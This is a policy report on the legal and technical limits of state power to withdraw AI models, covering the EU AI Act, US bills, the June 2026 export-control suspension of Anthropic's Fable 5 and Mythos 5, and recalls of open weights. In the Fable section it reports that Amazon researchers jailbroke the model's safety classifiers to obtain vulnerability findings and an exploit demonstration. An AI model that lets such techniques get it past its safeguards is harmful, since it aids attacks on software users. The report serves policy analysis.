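# The limits of state power to stop open-weight, foreign and internally deployed AI models

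## What it takes to stop an AI model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from one very large file of numbers. Governments have recently begun to take powers to stop these programs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that ignores a request to withdraw a general-purpose model, which is one that can handle many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, members of Congress have made three proposals that would let the government block dangerous frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time.

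A regulator with every legal power it could ask for may still fail to stop a model because people have already downloaded it, because its developer is in another country, or because its developer runs it only for its own staff and nobody outside the company knows. How much an order can achieve in those cases depends on how developers build, store and run their models.

### Weights, training and inference

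The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes more than a trillion, and each is a setting in a long calculation that turns an input (a question, a picture, some computer code) into an output. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault doesn't wipe out the whole run, and a late checkpoint is already a usable model.

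Inference means running the trained model to get answers, and it needs much less compute (chips and the hours they run) than training. The machine must hold one copy of the weights in memory. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to half a byte loses some quality but shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can handle. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized disk, but running it at a useful speed takes a good deal of data-centre hardware. Training is therefore expensive, running the model is cheaper, and copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file can also train the model further, to add a skill or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

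A developer's control over a model depends on what it does with the weights. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). The provider can log these requests, refuse some of them, or cut users off. If the model is published, or open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run it without the provider's help or knowledge. If it is deployed internally, only the company that developed it uses it, for instance for its own research and coding. The same model can be internal for some months, then hosted, then published.

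European legislators have recognised, if only in passing, that a company can do less about a model once it has handed out the file, and they expect less of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, deals among other things with systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Under its twelfth recital, providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could be expected to follow and report misuse. Where users get round the safeguards, the provider has to correct the problem only so far as is reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives an open-source release as an example.

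### From the chip to the user

Several organisations help produce an AI model. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips, and a specialised factory makes them. A data centre operator buys them by the thousand and supplies the electricity, cooling and network links. A developer, which may own the data centre or rent time in it, trains the model there. The resulting weights usually exist in several copies: the working version, backups, and checkpoints saved during training.

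The next step depends on whether the developer hosts the model, publishes it or keeps it for itself. To host it, the developer loads copies onto inference servers, either its own or those of a cloud company, which may also sell access to the model. To publish it, the developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a website that stores models for download; Hugging Face is the best known. Most users then reach the model through an app, such as a chatbot on a phone or an assistant inside an office program. The app's maker is often a different company, which either sends users' requests to the host or runs a downloaded copy itself. If the developer keeps the model for itself, the chain ends where the weights are stored, with no hub, outside app or customer.

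Every link offers the state a possible lever, meaning a company, object or service that officials can act on to make the model harder to build, get or run. These levers work at different speeds. Refusing to let a developer buy chips may slow its next model, but doesn't stop it from running a finished one on chips it already has. Telling an app store to remove an app works the same day, but leaves the website behind the app running.

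### Five things an order can aim at

"Stop" can mean several things in this debate. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order emergency action. Slowing, suspending and shutting down a model are different actions, and it is not obvious whose use of the model they cover. An official might want any of five distinct results.

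- Ending training. The developer or the data centre halts the run, which is quick. The checkpoints survive, so the developer can resume later, or use the latest checkpoint as it is.
- Preventing release. The developer finishes the model but offers it to nobody outside. The company's own staff can still use it, and a thief can still steal it.
- Ending public access. The provider of a hosted model switches off the service, or a hub takes down the download page. In the hub's case, everybody who already has the file keeps it.
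- Ending all use. Here the developer's own researchers have to stop as well, along with any customer who runs a copy on private machines. No one has to delete anything, so the use can start again the moment somebody decides to disobey.
- Deleting every copy. This includes backups, checkpoints and, if the order is to mean much, the altered versions that other people have made from the original. Even then, a developer with the same data, code and chips could train something very similar.

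An order can fully achieve one of these and completely miss another. If the danger is that people will use a hosted chatbot to help with a cyberattack, ending public access may be enough. If the worry is what the model does inside the developer's own network, switching off the public service does little about it. If the weights are already circulating, an order may take the model off the market without stopping people from running their own copies.

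### Four questions to put to any order

Whether an order can get the result it aims at comes down to four questions:

1. Whom can the state order and punish?
2. Where are the copies?
3. What do they need in order to run?
4. How would the state know that they are running?

Any government can order a company anywhere in the world to stop a model, but to punish a company that refuses, it needs something within its reach, such as the company's staff, bank account, revenue from local customers or a valuable licence. Being able to punish a cloud company or app store that the model depends on may be enough, even if the government can't punish the developer.

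The copies matter because an order to one holder binds only that holder. A careful inventory would include the developer's backups and the copies held by cloud companies that host the model, customers who run it on their own servers, and people who downloaded it. Larger models need far more hardware to run, as the arithmetic above suggests, so the state has more leverage over a model that fills a rack of scarce chips than over one that fits on a gaming computer. The state also needs to know whether the model has stopped, because an order that nobody can check depends on the holder's goodwill. An official can easily check a public service by sending it a question and seeing whether an answer comes back, but a copy on a private machine with no internet connection gives almost no outward sign that it is running.

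All four questions have answers for a hosted model whose developer is a domestic company. The company has offices and assets in the country, and it can name the data centres that hold its copies. The copies run on large, conspicuous hardware, and anyone can see whether the service is up. This helps explain why an order of June 2026 concerning two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked within hours.

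### An empowered regulator on paper: the EU

The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of powers already in force over general-purpose models. The European Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, and they apply to a model's "provider". Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", so the definition includes companies that give their models away.

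To stop a model, regulators first need information about it. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may request the documents that a provider has to keep and anything else they need to judge whether it complies. If this information is insufficient, or if they want to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities), *Article 92* allows them to evaluate the model. They can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

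Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, so on a plain reading the Commission could request the strongest measure without a full evaluation if it could show that the measure was necessary. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

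These four articles let the European Commission request measures from a provider and back its requests with fines. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, even a small laboratory with hardly any income. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The articles contain no power to switch off a server, seize a disk, or give orders to a model hub or cloud company that is not itself the provider.

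It is not entirely clear what recalling a model means. Article 3, as originally worded, defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (the finished products that people use), not for the models inside them. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which is close to preventing release or ending public access. Recall applies once organisations already have the system, and covers any step meant to return it to its provider, retire it from service or disable it. Somebody who returns a downloaded model still has the file, so only retiring or disabling the model would have any effect, and both need the cooperation of whoever holds the copy. Article 93 does not list ending training or deleting weights among its measures, though the Commission could perhaps try to get either as a way of reducing risk.

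Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but enforcement had to wait another year. Article 113, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies most of the penalties chapter from August 2025 but excludes Article 101. Articles 91 to 93 are in a chapter with no early date, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Officials do not seem eager to use the strongest measures. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, they describe technical talks with companies as "a first tool of choice" and keep the formal powers for cases where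 talks are not enough.

Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) also describes a gap in the coverage. Commission guidance presumes systemic risk mainly from the amount of compute used in training. A "student" model, which learns from a stronger model's answers, can gain much of that model's ability with far less compute, and the guidance does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. The Commission can designate a student model on other grounds, but it must first become aware of the model.

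### The three American proposals

Congress has passed nothing comparable. As of 4 December 2026 there were three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a separate Senate draft would also let the government block a release but would displace the states' rules.

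Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, had civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. They also say it is the only one that deals directly with the pace of development, because the regulator could make companies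 keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model.

Of the five results, the three proposals mostly aim at preventing release. SAFE AI also extends back towards training and into the developer's own use. Its sponsors want "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" as well (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether "stop" means taking a model away from the public or ending its use altogether. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

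### Where the questions lose their answers

Even if all of this became law and the regulator had able staff and a generous budget, it still could not locate every copy of a model whose weights had been published. A domestic developer eager to comply could take down its own download page within an hour, but it would have no list of the people who saved the file or passed it on, and no access to their machines.

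A hosted model from a foreign developer presents almost the opposite problem. Its copies may be in a handful of known buildings, and its use shows that the service is running, but the state may be unable to enforce orders or penalties against the developer. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place models on the EU market, and it requires some of them to appoint an authorised representative in the EU to answer to regulators. But a company with no assets or staff in Europe, and little interest in European customers, can ignore a fine.

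When a domestic developer uses a model only internally, the state could punish the company and search the premises where the copies are kept. But officials may not know the model exists, because there is no public service to test, no download page and no customer who might complain. They learn only what the developer tells them, unless an employee talks or they have inspectors inside the company.

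In all three cases, every copy of the model needs electricity and chips with enough memory to run it. Many proposals for control therefore focus on hardware, but small models are harder to control this way because they run on ordinary computers. The cases can also combine. When a foreign developer publishes its weights, the state has neither a company within reach nor a list of the copies. If a domestic buyer then runs the model privately, the state may not know about that either.

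## An order that worked within hours: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A hosted model from a domestic developer ought to be the easiest kind to stop. In June 2026 the US government got one taken offline in an evening. Its developer was Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In April Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own systems before attackers found the flaws. The programme began with 12 companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), and had grown to roughly 200 organisations by June, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

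### From release to restoration

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

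Researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June and then, at their suggestion, with the Treasury Secretary. The officials had no compulsory procedure to use. An executive order of 2 June had provided for government testing of advanced models before release, but only for developers that volunteered.

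On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put both versions under export control and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off every customer in the world. The threat of penalties seems to have been why the order succeeded where the request had failed, although lawyers soon began to doubt the order's legal basis.

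Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US companies and agencies on it. The controls on Fable 5, the version the public had been using, stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

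He lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing capacity for testing them.

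### The letter and its legal basis

An export control requires a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these rules for civilian technology. BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone, which takes time, or it can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but the June 2026 order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

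Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau could send such a letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter.

The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it:

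- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act. It lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

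Neither ground fits well. For the first, the same section of the Act requires consultation and public notice before the government identifies a technology as "emerging". On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps and what would have to happen for him to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The second ground concerns a short list of countries, but the letter imposing the controls covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

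### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Under US law, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a German engineer who is there on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export. The rule depends on the person's citizenship or permanent residency, not their location. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

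Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. That would have left Fable 5 open to foreign students, visa holders and tourists in the United States. A network address usually indicates which country a user is in, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order was already in force.

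Business customers made it even harder to sort users by nationality, because Anthropic would have had to identify foreign nationals among its customers' staff as well as among its own account holders. Many of these customers had built the model into their own tools through an API. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that an American firm whose foreign employees used such tools might itself be making deemed exports.

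The worldwide shutdown was therefore Anthropic's way of complying, and the letter did not explicitly require it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that cutting everyone off may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to see what else the company could have done by that evening without risking prosecution. The letter's wording also does not prove that officials were mainly worried about foreigners. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that they used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available, and an export control has to be about foreign people or places. Earlier that day, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down for all users.

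The order also applied inside Anthropic. A researcher there with a foreign passport and no green card was a foreign person, so letting that researcher use Mythos 5, even in San Francisco, would have been a deemed export. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. These employees were without Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the letter of 26 June restored their access.

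### What the order left running

Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service within a day of the controls ending. The published wording of the letter did not require the company to delete or hand over a copy, or to stop training the model's successor.

The order also allowed some internal use. A US citizen using the model on Anthropic's own premises exports nothing, so the licence requirement did not apply. (The letter also mentioned "in-country" transfers, but in the export regulations that term refers to an item changing hands inside a foreign country.) Anthropic announced that it was removing access "for all users" but did not say whether that included its American staff, who could still use the model under the letter's terms. Of the five results an official might want from an order, this one ended public access and partly restricted use within the company, based on nationality.

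Older models also remained available. The directive covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the earlier Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed that they still had the preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join Glasswing but learned that it would get no access. The Next Web observed that Anthropic appeared to be deciding case by case who kept the preview, since the order gave no instructions about it.

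The shutdown probably did not keep the abilities Amazon had found out of attackers' hands. Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7, could find them all. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. An administration official replied, in effect, that Mythos was in a class of its own and that other models did not reach the bar. That may well be true of Mythos without safeguards, but Amazon's technique had drawn out only abilities that the public could get from other models, which the letter to Anthropic did not affect.

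### Acting fast and giving reasons

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to how the government had made it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also objected to the standard, arguing that every safeguard now in use can be bypassed in some narrow way, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release a new one.

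The argument for acting first is that a delay can't be undone if the danger is real. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a quick and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because the government stops the transfer first and settles the technical merits later. Officials also wanted time to prepare. One told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak when it could have fixed it or paused access.

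This is a decent defence of what happened on the first evening. A provider can restore a hosted model as easily as withdraw it, so a mistaken suspension means users lose some days of service, whereas a successful attack on a bank or a power grid could do far more harm. The defence is weaker for the following two and a half weeks, when the government had time to set out its evidence and what Anthropic had to do, but published neither. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, Axios still found it unclear how the company had met his concerns.

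The episode may have made later government requests more persuasive, because companies had just seen that the government could issue an order instead. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, though it is impossible to say how much the Anthropic letter influenced that decision. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

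### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order rested on the assumption, which no court has tested, that someone who sends a model a question and gets an answer has received an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, or any access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees who handle them directly. A control on the model's answers is more promising in some cases, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a reply explaining how a cyberweapon works might qualify. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Lutnick's letter named the two models and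 no particular kind of answer.

That leaves access, but BIS's own past statements weigh against treating access as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

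Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use its access to train a student model, a practice called distillation. If the student gains much of the original's ability, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program with great effort, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

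Under the current rules, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary customers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, still found the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because the legal basis is weak, the next developer to receive such a letter could refuse to comply, ask a court to suspend the order and have a fair chance of winning. The order still worked in June because Anthropic chose to comply first and argue afterwards.

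### Why compliance took less than five hours

Commerce had to order just one company, Anthropic, and Lutnick needed only to write to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has its headquarters, executives and much of its staff in the United States. A criminal case would have been especially damaging because the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public.

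The order also worked because American companies held the copies. Customers used the models through Anthropic's own services or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They had no copies of their own to return or erase, so it didn't matter what hardware they owned.

Millions of people could see that Fable 5 had stopped responding, but people outside Anthropic had no similar way to check that its foreign employees had stopped using the models. As far as has been reported, the government had no inspectors at the company.

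## Weights already published: what a recall order can reach

On 27 July 2026, six weeks after one letter took Fable 5 offline, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the world's strongest models. It had launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 17 July. Publishing the weights put the model beyond the reach of any similar order. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers anywhere could then use, copy, modify and distribute them.

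According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and is a 1.56-terabyte download. The download takes about three and a half hours on a fast office connection.

### How copies spread

Most people get open weights from a model hub, whose download counters give some idea of how many do so. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. According to a Hugging Face post soon afterwards, the smaller model had 2 million downloads from OpenAI's own page and the larger one had 430,000. Three versions converted for personal computers by the software groups LM Studio and Unsloth AI had another 1.46 million between them. So more than a third of the downloads from the five most popular gpt-oss pages came from pages that OpenAI did not run.

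These counts are rough, because a company's servers may fetch the same model many times, while a copy handed to a colleague on a disk isn't counted. The counts also leave out people who use the model through a hosting company. A regulator can learn from them that a great many copies exist, but not how many or where they are. A model's size doesn't seem to deter people much. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, passed 400,000 downloads in a month, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025).

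People also compress the models they download, train them further or merge them with other models. Within a week of the Chinese company DeepSeek publishing its R1 model in January 2025, there were 550 such derivatives with about 3 million downloads, according to the Hugging Face post. By March 2026, the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, had over 100,000 derivatives on the hub, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

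Derivatives make a recall harder to enforce. The simplest way to find a forbidden file is to compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, with that of the original, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Third parties already offer compressed versions of K3, such as GrEarl's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. Another user's Hugging Face repository carries Moonshot AI's own description of the model and apparently a copy of the files.

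A model's name may also disappear. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model from a Kimi model, according to Slashdot, but customers could hardly have guessed this from the name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares the problem to Huawei equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Unlike a radio, which stays on its tower until someone removes it, a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". The committee expects the resulting products to be far harder to trace than equipment, and says replacing them may take months.

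People also share copies outside the hubs. In a torrent, a common form of file sharing, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

### A recall that misses one copy in a thousand

Even a recall that removed 99.9% of a million copies of a model would leave 1,000. If each holder of a surviving copy passed on one new copy a day, and the recipients did the same, the number would double daily and reach a million again in ten days. Starting from a single copy, it would take twenty days.

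Eliminating the model would require a near-perfect removal rate. If each of the million copies has the same, independent chance of removal, that chance must be about 99.99993% to give even odds that none survives. Recalls of faulty cars fall far short of this, even though the manufacturer usually knows who owns them.

This sum somewhat understates what a recall can achieve, because it only measures whether the file survives. Many of the 999,000 people who lost their copies might never look for another. A thousand determined holders can make a model available again without making it as widely used as before, and for some dangers the number of users matters more than whether the file survives.

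### What a publisher can do when ordered

Open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Still, the European Commission can now request a recall under Article 93 of the AI Act, and a publisher that wanted to comply could take several steps.

A recall order could have the files removed from the model's official page. That would immediately end the easiest downloads and break software that fetches the weights from that page during installation, so some businesses would lose the model without choosing to. Copies on other accounts' pages would stay up unless the hub removed them too.

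The publisher could also try to end the licence that lets others use the weights, but whether it can depends on the licence's terms. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence whose copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so the company can't withdraw that permission, though it can set new terms for its next model. Some Chinese developers have kept more control over large customers. Kimi K2's licence required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that under newer licences, some large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements.

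A large company would probably stop using a model if it lost its licence, because its lawyers, investors and customers would insist. Other users have less to fear. Özcan and colleagues show how hard licence terms are to enforce with the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited military use. The publisher has to find the violator and then sue, quite possibly in a foreign court.

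Ordering a publisher to stop updates achieves very little, because the weights are a finished file and a two-year-old copy works as well as it did when new. It will fall behind newer models with or without the order. The order could also backfire if it kept the publisher from offering a safer replacement.

Last, the publisher could warn users. Without a list of them, it would have to rely on public notices, which companies with compliance staff would read but many hobbyists would miss. A notice would also lead some people to save a copy, because they would learn from it that the model is dangerous and about to become scarce.

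What the publisher can't do is switch the copies off.

### Models that developers tried to take back

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, then one of the best language models outside the big companies' own services, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone shared the weights as a torrent, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. At Meta's request, Hugging Face removed copies that users had uploaded. Later in March, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that downloaded the weights from a duplicate download site. GitHub removed the script within a day.

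The companies that Meta could reach cooperated quickly, but this made little difference because the torrent kept circulating. By the middle of March, hobbyists were running the smaller versions of LLaMA on laptops. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left little reason to contain the leaked model.

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2, realised that it had skipped a required test for toxic output, and took the files down about a day later. Other people had already saved the weights and uploaded them again, which the model's irrevocable Apache licence allowed them to do. That August, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its Hugging Face page, and copies soon appeared on the same hub under other accounts.

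None of these was a government recall backed by penalties, and a state could have pressed the hubs much harder. But in the two 2024 withdrawals, the publisher itself wanted the model gone, and a state can't count on that.

Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the weights remained free to download, as the Brussels think tank CEPS notes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). CEPS describes a ban on open models as a restriction on a file that spreads through mirrors, torrents and repositories in several countries at once. It wants the EU to put duties on the hubs that host models, which is a sensible place to start, though the LLaMA torrent did not pass through a hub.

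### Washington and Kimi K3

American officials had been thinking about restricting Chinese open-weight models for at least a year before K3. Its launch revived the idea. Within hours K3 led a public ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, as Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 20 July Axios described the options that officials had considered, and ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises them:

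- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist;
- security warnings to businesses from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office;
- an executive order making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if attackers later compromised them;
- rules under the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains, aimed at Chinese open models.

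Commerce circulated a draft of the supply-chain rules in the summer of 2025. Officials who worried about harming innovation blocked all these efforts, but by July 2026 several of them had left and the security hawks had gained influence. Still, Axios's sources did not expect an outright ban. One described the real strategy as "slower and more durable", meaning procurement rules, threats of blacklisting, and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

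When Axios published its report, Moonshot had promised the K3 weights but not yet released them. For ten days the company presumably held every copy, and stopping the model completely would have been physically simple, but only the Chinese government was in a position to order it. Any American ban after 27 July would have had to deal with copies that people already held.

No ban came. The White House's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly left out American open-weight models altogether, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had still not blacklisted Chinese developers over the copying of American models, or broadly banned their models from the commercial market. (Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, was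 already on the Entity List.)

Congress focused on the government's own purchases. On 1 October two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models, and make agencies remove any they already had. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, naming ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither was law when Zhou wrote.

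The House committees published their report on 20 November. Its 12 recommendations included keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). In early December an American company could still download K3 and build a product on it.

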